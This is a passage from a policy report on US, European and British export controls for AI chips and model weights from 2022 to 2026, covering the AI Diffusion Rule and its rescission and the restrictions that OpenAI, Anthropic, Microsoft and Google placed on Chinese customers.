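The president might have tried to restrict model access under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for most sanctions. But the act exempts informational materials, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control interprets the exemption as excluding works that don't yet exist when the parties make their deal. Under that interpretation, the exemption would not cover answers a model generates on request,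 but a developer could have challenged the interpretation in court.

### Chips and reports

On October 7, 2022, BIS began to require licenses for exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. The rule also covered items for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. In the follow-up rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS explained that AI models trained on such chips could help to design and use advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wanted these models to surpass American military capabilities. BIS was therefore already worried about what AI models could do, but it restricted the hardware for making them rather than the models themselves.

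The 2022 thresholds combined a chip's processing power with the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test, which brought both chips under the controls. It also extended the license requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, wherever they operated. BIS would generally refuse licenses for such companies.

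These rules did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) notes that BIS imposed no restrictions on cloud providers and only asked for comments on possible ones. The Federal Register notice *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the comment deadline to January 17, 2024, so the question was still open at the end of 2023. BIS was asking about customers who rent computing power to develop large models, rather than companies that pay to use a finished model, such as GPT-4 through Microsoft.

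President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. According to BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, the order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models", and from anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster. A dual-use foundation model was, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could pose serious security risks, for example by making biological weapons easier to design. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting requirement for models applied to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

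The order required developers to describe their training runs, who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. It did not require them to ask permission to train or sell the model, and it did not limit which foreign customers they could serve.

It also directed Commerce to propose requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce published the proposal in January 2024. According to BIS, it also drew on a January 2021 order about identifying foreign cloud customers. Like the question in the chip rule, the proposal concerned training on rented computers.

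### Europe, Britain and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Most Western countries coordinate their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes Russia but not China. Members agree on a common list and write it into their own laws. At the end of 2023, that list, the annex to the EU's dual-use regulation and Britain's strategic export control lists all had no entry for AI models or their weights.

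All three lists contained "neural computers". The entry describes machines whose hardware adjusts the connections between their components based on earlier data. It does not describe language models, which are software running on ordinary AI chips.

The EU's definition of an export might have let regulators control more than the American one did. Under the 2021 regulation, exporting includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. An official could argue that letting someone in Shanghai run a model on a server in Paris makes the software available to them, although the regulation does not settle the point. The argument had little practical effect because the EU's control list had no entry for AI models.

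European and British authorities could also require a license for an unlisted item in special cases, such as when the item was meant for weapons of mass destruction or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. None of this limited ordinary commercial access.

European and British politicians were focused on AI issues other than Chinese access to American models. EU negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023 on the AI Act, which governs what companies may offer inside the EU and does not restrict whom they serve in China. Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China signed a joint declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration contained no commitment to limit foreign access to models.

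### Why no government limited model access

The best-documented reason is that American officials had chosen to control advanced AI through chips. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argued for this approach soon afterwards. Training a cutting-edge model at reasonable cost took thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips. Chips are also physical objects made by only a few companies, so customs officers can count them.

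Chip controls made it harder for China to build a rival to GPT-4, but they did not stop anyone in China from using GPT-4. Officials may have thought this mattered less because a Chinese weapons laboratory would be reluctant to send its questions to an American company. CSET made that argument about rented chips, noting that Chinese organizations doing military work were unlikely to trust a foreign cloud with their data. Extending the argument to model access is an inference, and it has little bearing on an AI company that wants ordinary answers to train its own model on.

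Doubt about BIS's legal authority helps explain why it did not restrict API access. Its published opinions treated similar services as outside the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote use, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. This is evidence of BIS's later view, which may not have been why it did not act in 2023.

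CSET pointed out in January 2024 that BIS could also extend section 744.6, the rule it had applied to weapons in 2009, to Americans who provide cloud computing to Chinese customers. A similar rule could have covered access to models, although foreign providers could have avoided it by keeping Americans out of the sale.

Doubts about legal authority are a much weaker explanation for the lack of controls on model weights. In 2018 Congress told the government to identify and control emerging technologies essential to national security, and that November BIS asked for public comments on a list of candidates that included neural networks and natural language processing. BIS could easily have added a separate control entry for model weights.

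There was also no agreed way to decide which models were dangerous enough to restrict. CSET told BIS that it knew of no standard definition of "capabilities of concern". A model may acquire a dangerous ability late in training, and its developer may not discover it until after extensive testing. Computing power is easier to measure, but a low threshold would flag more models than officials could review, and a high one would miss smaller models with the same abilities. Despite these difficulties, Biden used computing thresholds in his October 2023 executive order. A threshold for a license could have been just as crude, though companies wrongly covered by it would have lost sales as well as facing extra paperwork.

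Government and industry both openly expressed commercial concerns. When a member of Congress passed on a complaint that the 2022 chip rule was too broad, BIS replied that it shared the concern about American controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA (2024)) warned that making cloud providers report on customers' models would drive business to foreign rivals. It represents companies that sell cloud services, so it had an interest in making that argument.

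CSET, which had less to gain, also advised against restricting Chinese customers' access to chips through the cloud. American companies dominated the market, but the Indian provider Yotta had already ordered 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and planned to order another 16,000. CSET also feared that a ban would increase demand for Chinese chips and deprive Washington of useful information about Chinese AI projects.

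These comments were about chips and cloud computing, and they apply only partly to closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic were already refusing Chinese customers, so a ban on direct sales to China would have cost them very little. Microsoft would have lost more, because it sold OpenAI's models to some Chinese businesses through Azure. But requiring a license for every foreign customer could have cut the industry off from most of its market.

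A simpler explanation is that the problem was new. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT had been out for 13 months and GPT-4 for nine, and BIS was still fixing its 2022 chip rule. The leading developers already excluded China, so officials had little reason to prioritize a rule on model access. This explanation is inferred from the timing, but it fits the events well and doesn't assume a hidden motive.

Some people see the encryption disputes of the 1990s as a reason for caution about restricting AI exports. The United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, so Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption at home and a weakened version abroad. After Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread across the internet in 1991, federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. His supporters printed the source code in a book, because the rules did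 not restrict printed books, and people abroad scanned it back into a computer.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government, and in 1996 a federal judge held that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. President Clinton had moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in 1996, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the remaining limits on ordinary commercial products.

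There is no good evidence that officials left model access alone in 2023 because of the history of encryption controls. That history is also a poor guide to what would happen if they did restrict access. The encryption controls failed largely because anyone with a copy of a program such as PGP could copy it again, and because foreign programmers could write their own. Foreign competitors could also weaken limits on closed models by building their own, but a customer who gets an answer from GPT-4 has no copy of the model to pass on. The experience with PGP is a better guide to what would happen if someone leaked a model's weights.

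## The first attempts to control closed models as exports, 2024 and 2025

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS put the weights of the largest closed AI models on its export control list for the first time. During the previous year, the Commerce Department and members of Congress had proposed other limits on foreigners' use of American AI. None of these measures would by itself have stopped a customer in China from using a model through an API, and the government never enforced any of them.

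### Three proposals in 2024

On January 29, 2024, Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies, and the foreign firms that resell their services, to verify the identity of each foreign customer and record the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and network addresses. A provider that knew a foreign customer was training a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks would have had to report it to Commerce within 15 days. Commerce could also have ordered providers to restrict or close the accounts of certain foreign persons, or of customers in certain countries, to stop hackers from using American servers.

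The proposal defined a cloud service as one that lets the customer run software that is "not predefined". A rented server meets that definition, but ChatGPT does not, because the customer can use only the model OpenAI has loaded. A company in Shenzhen would have had to identify itself before training its own model on Amazon's machines, but not before sending requests to GPT-4.

Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when the administration changed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports on AI training. The duty to identify customers was based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which remained in force, but Commerce had not finalized that part of the rule by the end of 2025.

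On May 8, 2024, Reuters reported that Commerce was considering export controls on closed models themselves. Its three unnamed sources expected any rule to target China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They said officials might use the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, 10²⁶ training operations, which no released model was thought to have reached. The plan was far from final, and Commerce declined to comment. It was unclear from the report whether officials wanted to restrict copies of the models or access to them. BIS used the same threshold in its rule eight months later, so the rule probably came out of these discussions.

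In the same week, a bipartisan group in the House introduced the ENFORCE Act (Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act). It would have let BIS require licenses for AI systems that could, for example, make it much easier to build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. BIS has little power over published software, and the sponsors wanted it to be able to control open-weight models as well. The bill would also have let BIS control what Americans do in connection with such systems, even when they export no item. BIS might have used that power to restrict API access, which its cloud opinions treated as a service.

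The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 3 on May 22, 2024, but the full House never voted on it. It expired with that Congress in January 2025, as did the first version of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on the remote use of controlled items.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips. It required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and quotas for most other countries. For models, it created ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. That count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and selecting the data.

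BIS included a formula for counting operations. When a simple network processes one piece of training data, each of its parameters takes part in about two calculations. Correcting the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A developer can therefore estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the amount of training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × data

Training data for language models is counted in tokens. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by 405 billion by 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38% of the threshold. Meta published the same figure for the model's training.

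OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing used to train models, estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or about a fifth of the threshold. It estimates roughly 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, a closed model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Even if that is twice the true figure, Grok 3 was well above the threshold. Under 4E091, xAI would have needed a license or an exception to send Grok 3's weights abroad, while OpenAI could have sent GPT-4's weights to an ordinary company in Shanghai without either.

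BIS did not control models like GPT-4 because it believed that doing so would achieve nothing, since companies already stored the weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

The rule also addressed training on another model's answers. A developer that used more than a tenth of its training operations on unpublished text from a single closed model would have had to add the operations used to generate that text, and those used to train the closed model, to its own total. A small model trained mainly on Grok 3's answers could therefore have counted as above the threshold. This provision affected only how the new model's weights were classified, and the rule did not prohibit anyone from collecting the answers.

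### Why open-weight models were exempt

BIS exempted all models with published weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and considered the best ones less powerful than the best closed models. It also thought the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, because small companies could adapt them and independent researchers could study their safety. A developer could train an open-weight model further and keep the result private without coming under the control, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. BIS gave that limit as 2 × 10²⁵ operations in its explanation but 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the regulation, or a quarter of a separate benchmark figure if that was higher.

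Under the exemption, a company would have needed a license to give one Indian customer a private copy of a model above the threshold, but not to publish the same weights for everyone, including the Chinese army. This created an odd incentive to publish, though few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid applying for a license. BIS was restricting private transfers while leaving publication, which gives far more people access, to the developers' commercial interests. It promised to keep watching open-weight models and to reconsider if the risks grew.

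BIS also meant to exempt closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, because nobody would bother to steal a model worse than one they could download. But the regulation measured a model's strength by the number of operations used to train it, not by test scores. It exempted a closed model if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as good as the best open-weight one with the most efficient published methods.

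This exemption would have made no difference in January 2025. Llama 3.1 had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. By the same formula, the main training run of DeepSeek-V3, which a Hangzhou company had published in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A closed model trained with less than either amount was already below the 10²⁶ threshold. The exemption would have mattered only once matching the best open-weight model took more than 10²⁶ operations. After that, each better open-weight model could have raised the threshold for closed ones.

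### Who could have received a copy

Anyone exporting weights above the threshold needed a license for every destination unless an exception applied. BIS made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company's ultimate parent also had to be headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company could not qualify by opening a subsidiary in Germany.

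| Who would receive or use the model | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| A French company storing the weights in France | No license application, if the storage site met BIS's security conditions |
| An American company storing them in its own data center in India | The same |
| An American company storing them in Shanghai | A license, because the exception did not cover China |
| An Indian company storing them anywhere | A license, which BIS would normally refuse |
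| A Chinese company storing them anywhere | A license, which BIS would normally refuse |
| A customer anywhere using the model through an API | Nothing new |

BIS said in one passage of its explanation that every application would face a presumption of denial, but the regulation applied that presumption only to end users headquartered in countries not on the list of allies.

The rule treated foreign employees more leniently than foreign companies. BIS waived the license requirement for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or in the listed places. An American AI company could have kept its Chinese engineers without applying for licenses, although those engineers could also have taken knowledge or a file to China.

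The control also covered weights produced by foreign companies. Under a "foreign direct product" rule, the United States claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. BIS extended this approach to model weights by treating a data center as a kind of factory and its chips as major components. If a developer in Paris trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights were also under American control. The developer could have kept them in France under the exception, but would have needed a BIS license to sell a copy to a bank in Brazil. Compressing the model or training it further on other chips would not have changed that.

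The rule also gave cloud companies a duty that resembled part of the 2024 proposal. If a provider helped train a model above the threshold for a company headquartered outside the allied list, or for such a company's American subsidiary, BIS told it to treat the job as a warning sign. BIS expected the provider to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights, and either apply for a license or tell the customer about the license requirement. Companies that obtained chips under the allied exception also had to promise not to rent them to customers from outside the list for such training. These provisions restricted remote training but not remote use of a finished model.

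### Copies, not answers

ECCN 4E091 listed only model weights, which API customers never receive. In its explanation of the rule, BIS described apps and APIs as means of access "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions".

BIS chose this deliberately because it wanted people abroad to benefit from American models while the weights stayed in secure places. It accepted that American developers might need to store weights in foreign data centers to give foreign customers good service. Its reasoning resembled Shevlane's case for structured access, except that the government would decide where the weights could go.

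The rule would therefore have changed almost nothing for people in China who used American models. A programmer in Shenzhen who used Claude through a reseller was breaking Anthropic's terms with or without the rule. Microsoft could have kept selling OpenAI's models to Chinese businesses from its data centers outside the mainland, as long as it met the storage conditions for any weights above the threshold. Chinese rules on public AI services did not depend on the American regulation.

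A control on access would have had much larger effects. Microsoft would have needed licenses for those sales. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced government penalties if their checks failed, which would have given them a stronger reason to look for Chinese companies using foreign accounts.

The control on weights mainly prohibited things that the leading closed developers were not doing. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sell copies of their best models to Chinese companies. The license requirement would not have stopped thieves, although the storage conditions might have made it harder to steal weights from a foreign data center. The rule's limits on chips mattered much more to Chinese AI developers, because those limits would have made it harder to buy or rent large numbers of advanced chips through third countries.

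### The case for the rule and the objections to it

BIS argued that because nobody can take back a leaked file, a single diversion (a transfer to someone other than the approved recipient) could give a terrorist group permanent use of an advanced model. It also pointed out that Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and files are much easier to move. For these reasons, it wanted a worldwide requirement instead of one that covered only China.

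That is a good argument for protecting weights, but it doesn't show that BIS chose the right models to protect. BIS called the number of training operations a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures. The proxy works best when developers use similar methods. DeepSeek-V3 competed with leading American models of 2024, though its main training run used only about a thirtieth of the operations needed to reach the threshold. Even if DeepSeek had been an American company and had kept the weights private, 4E091 would not have covered them.

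Industry objected mainly to the chip controls. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and drive buyers to other suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that countries with quotas would turn to China. Both companies stood to lose sales, but a country that cannot get American chips does have a reason to look elsewhere. Anthropic instead asked the government to keep the framework and tighten some of the chip limits. It also had an interest, because it competed with foreign developers who wanted those chips.

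Allied governments objected to the division of countries. The allied list omitted 17 of the 27 European Union members, including Poland, a NATO member. It also omitted Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India. The European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. BIS had chosen places with measures against diversion and with companies likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests, but it did not explain its decision on each country, such as why Spain qualified and Portugal did not.

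These complaints apply less to the control on model weights. An API customer in Warsaw would have lost nothing, and few foreign companies had been offered a private copy of a frontier model. The control could still have hurt a government that wanted to run such a model on its own machines so that an American company couldn't switch it off. It would also have given Washington some authority over future exports by European developers. The official record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) lists 67 public comments on the rule as a whole.

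### A rule that nobody enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given companies until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. The department also cited the burden on companies and the damage to diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Industry and American partners and allies had already objected to the rule's effects, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

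Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule, and the agency planned to publish a formal notice later, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). On the same day, BIS issued new guidance on advanced chips and their use in training AI models. The administration was dropping the rule but keeping export controls on AI hardware.

The formal notice did not appear that year or for most of the next. ECCN 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, along with the rule on weights trained abroad. In June 2025, an American developer that wanted to sell a copy of a closed model above the threshold to an Indian company still needed a license that BIS would normally refuse, but BIS had announced that it would not enforce the requirement. The National Law Review pointed out in 2026 that the government could have resumed enforcement without a new rule,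 a comment period or any notice.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the announcement after a request for a legal decision. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it takes effect, and Congress can then reject it. Commerce had not submitted its announcement. It argued that all it had done was begin repealing the rule and tell the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime.

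GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated May 12, 2026, accepted half of this argument. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final, noting that one version of the press release described it as "announced" and another as "initiated", and that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to complete it. But GAO found that the order not to enforce the rule was final, because the order applied to every company and was not a draft or a request for comments. GAO concluded that this order was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

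The decision also confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". The law firm Pillsbury pointed this out to clients because the press release had not changed the law, and companies that relied on it were depending on the government not to enforce the rule. But GAO could not make BIS enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record, a step that senators have used to start the period for a vote to overturn an agency's action. BIS did not formally remove 4E091 until November 19, 2026.

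In the meantime, Commerce sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to the National Law Review. The press accounts collected in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describe a draft that would have sorted foreign buyers by how many chips they wanted. They do not mention a new control on closed models.

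### From limiting exports to promoting them

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for exporting American AI hardware, models, software and applications to countries willing to join an American-led AI alliance, so that they would not depend on Chinese suppliers. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program.

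The program helps groups of American companies sell complete AI packages to foreign buyers. Each package includes chips and servers, data storage, models, cybersecurity measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. A foreign health ministry, for example, could buy a working system from one group without negotiating separately with Nvidia, a cloud company and a model developer. The order lets the government support selected packages with loans, loan guarantees, insurance against political risks and diplomatic help.

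In March 2026, Commerce invited proposals for a 90-day period that began on April 1. Fudan University describes two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium must cover every layer, from hardware to applications, and keep an offer ready for buyers worldwide. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one deal and supplies only what that deal requires, which gives smaller companies a chance to take part. The secretary of commerce selects the consortia in consultation with other departments, including State and Energy.

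The program is meant for allies and partners, and it gave Chinese customers no new right to buy American models. Exporters still need any license the EAR require, and developers still decide which countries to serve. A package also doesn't have to include the weights, since the developer can run the model for the buyer on its own servers.

On paper, the AI Diffusion Rule could still have complicated some of these deals. An American company that ran a closed model for an Indian ministry in the company's own data center in Mumbai could have used the rule's exception. If the ministry wanted to own the copy and the model was above the threshold, the regulations still required a license that BIS would normally refuse. One part of Commerce was therefore promoting packages that could include an export still restricted by a rule that another part, BIS, was not enforcing.

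According to the analysis published by Fudan University in China, the program is another way for Washington to influence who gets advanced AI, by choosing the suppliers instead of examining each sale. This is partly right, because government loans and diplomatic support can steer a buyer toward the selected companies. But unlike a license requirement, the program does not bar companies that stay out of it from selling abroad.

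## How developers tightened their own rules on Chinese customers, 2024 to 2026

While the government drafted and then abandoned its control on model weights, developers made it harder for Chinese customers to buy access to their models. OpenAI began blocking requests from China in July 2024. Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based, in September 2025 and began asking some users for government ID in April 2026. Microsoft and Google kept selling to some of the customers their competitors refused.

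### OpenAI blocks API traffic

On June 24, 2024, OpenAI emailed developers whose accounts had sent requests from places it did not serve, warning that it would take "additional measures" from July 9 to block such traffic. Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* reprints the email.

BNN Bloomberg (2024) described OpenAI's block on access from China as enforcement of an existing policy. OpenAI did not explain in its statement why it acted that summer. Yicai's *US OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China* reports that Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, guessed that OpenAI was motivated by legal compliance and data security.

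Some developers who got the warning said they had done nothing wrong. unwire.hk (2024) collected complaints from users in Ukraine, Spain and Switzerland, all countries that OpenAI served. One said he used the API only from a server in America and from his home city of Dnipro.

Another developer eventually got an explanation from customer support and posted it on OpenAI's forum as *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*. About 5% of his app's traffic had probably come from China, Hong Kong and Macau. He advised others to admit only users from supported regions. These are the developers' own accounts, and OpenAI may have had data they did not mention. But his case suggests that the block reached well beyond developers in China, because anyone who built an app on OpenAI's models now had to monitor where its users were.

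### Microsoft keeps its business customers

Microsoft did not join OpenAI's block. Its Hong Kong office said that OpenAI "makes its own decisions", according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure China offers Chinese businesses a loophole to OpenAI's departure* reports that Microsoft China was courting developers on its official WeChat account the day after OpenAI's announcement. The block may therefore have sent some Chinese customers to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

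Microsoft emailed individual developers in mainland China that their access to OpenAI's models through Azure would end on October 21, but it let companies keep their access, according to Liu's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. Azure had been the only legitimate way for individuals there to use the models, as Feng notes in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*.

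Microsoft gave regulatory requirements as its reason. Feng calls them local requirements, which suggests that Microsoft was responding to Chinese rules rather than American ones.

### Anthropic looks at who owns the customer

Anthropic's terms already banned use in China, but they did not exclude a Chinese group's office in Singapore, a supported country. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic excluded every organization controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, including any that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. If a group in Hangzhou owns 80% of a Cayman Islands holding company that owns all of a Singapore firm, the Singapore firm cannot use Claude. Customers accept the policy on supported regions when they sign Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, which also bind their own users.

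Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff prefer. Such companies might build applications that end up serving the Chinese military, and might also train their own models on Claude's answers and then compete with American companies.

The last reason is partly commercial, since Anthropic gains when its competitors can't use Claude. But the rule also cost it sales. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* puts the revenue at stake in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps a few percent of the more than $5 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic had announced that August. The rule also fits the views of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg Government's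 *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

The argument about legal compulsion is stronger for some customers than for others. A company that builds surveillance software with Claude has much more to hand over to the authorities than a shipping company that uses Claude to fix its billing system, but the rule treats both the same way.

### OpenAI and Google keep selling in Singapore

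Anthropic's rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. In July 2026, however, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The listing does not make it illegal to sell them access to a model.

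OpenAI said it blocked direct access from mainland China but let certain Chinese-owned companies use its models in places where it could enforce safeguards and monitor for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access", it added, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). OpenAI meant the nationality of companies, which is closer to what Anthropic calls ownership. A Korean account of the same investigation, 최's *오픈AI·구글, 美 국방부 블랙리스트 中 기업에 AI 모델 판매*, adds that OpenAI's policy is also based on wanting AI shaped by democratic values to spread more widely than AI from authoritarian governments.

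OpenAI relies on catching misuse after it has given a customer access. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* reports that OpenAI said it had suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba in June 2026 because it suspected them of distillation, and had reported them to the US government. The case can be used to argue for or against this approach, since OpenAI did detect the suspicious activity, but only after it had delivered the answers.

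Google left Hong Kong out when it launched Bard in 2023. It later told the Financial Times that it offered its AI services in Hong Kong and Singapore under a usage policy that forbids distillation. Google also acknowledged that limiting sales by geography was not enough to stop sophisticated users.

A contract that bans distillation gives the seller grounds to close an account and perhaps to sue. Some lawyers think American developers could sue Chinese competitors for breaking such terms, according to an explainer in the Hindustan Times, but they expect conclusive evidence to be hard to gather. The same article describes other American companies as having rules similar to Anthropic's ban on Chinese companies. That is too broad, because OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's two main competitors, confirmed that they sell to Chinese-controlled companies in Singapore. For those two competitors, the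 sales support Anthropic's claim, reported in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, that it is the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies abroad.

### Identity checks

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organizations for a government ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API. Anthropic introduced checks for some consumer accounts a year later. Those users had to present a government photo ID and take a live selfie, and Anthropic added the checks to its privacy policy effective July 8, 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*.

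Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out photocopies, student cards and digital IDs. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies. This process asks much more of an ordinary user than the phone number OpenAI asked for in 2023, and it creates a store of sensitive data that needs protection.

Anthropic said its identity checks were meant to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and comply with legal obligations. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, which compares two versions of the company's help page, shows that this wording did not change. The stated reasons do not include China, although the checks can help Anthropic find accounts opened under false names. But Anthropic cannot tell from a passport where a user is now or who employs her.

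### Location, ownership and nationality

Blocking by location is the easiest of the three methods to apply, because software can check the network address, phone number or payment card behind every request against the seller's list of countries. But it also turns away a Canadian tourist in Shanghai and the Beijing office of a German bank, and it misses a Chinese company's foreign offices and anyone in China whose traffic appears to come from elsewhere.

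To block customers by ownership, the seller has to find out who owns each business customer, and who owns those owners. Banks already do similar work, because the US Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties own at least half of it. Ownership records are often incomplete, and a company can change hands after it signs up.

The seller also has to decide what makes a parent company Chinese. Tencent's largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch group, so a test based only on shareholdings could fail to count Tencent as Chinese. Anthropic avoids this problem by using the location of the parent company's headquarters.

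An ownership rule excludes a harmless game studio just because a Chinese group bought it. A strict 50% threshold would also miss a company in which a Chinese group holds 40% of the shares but chooses the chief executive. Anthropic's broader wording about control could cover that company if Anthropic learned of the arrangement. An ownership rule does little about individual subscribers because there is no ownership to check.

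To block people by nationality, a company needs an identity document from each person and a rule for people with ties to more than one country. Under the American rule on deemed exports, for example, an engineer born in Wuhan who later became Canadian counts as Canadian. A seller that refused all Chinese citizens would turn away a dissident who fled Beijing and a scientist who has lived in Toronto for twenty years, but would still serve a Canadian who works for a Chinese weapons laboratory. None of the companies' steps described here excluded people for their citizenship alone, but the US government used nationality as its test in June 2026, when it stopped foreign access to two Anthropic models.

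Suppose a Canadian engineer works for a Singapore software company wholly owned by a parent company in Hangzhou, and she wants to ask an American model to find a bug. The table shows the result under each method for her case and a few variations. The last column assumes the seller refuses Chinese citizens.

| Who sends the request | By location | By ownership | By nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Canadian engineer, at her desk in Singapore | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
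| The same engineer, visiting the head office in Hangzhou | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Her Chinese colleague, at the next desk in Singapore | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| The engineer, after she joins a Singaporean bank with no Chinese owner | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A Chinese citizen at the same bank | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

A seller that refused all non-Americans would turn the Canadian away in every row. At her first desk, Anthropic's terms exclude her because her employer's parent company is Chinese. OpenAI might serve her there, since it accepts some but not all Chinese-owned companies in such places.

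The best method depends on which risk the seller wants to prevent. If a parent company might obtain what its subsidiary learns, an engineer's nationality is irrelevant and Anthropic's rule comes closest to addressing the risk. If one skilled person might seek help with a cyberattack, knowing who owns her employer helps little, and monitoring her requests would be more useful.

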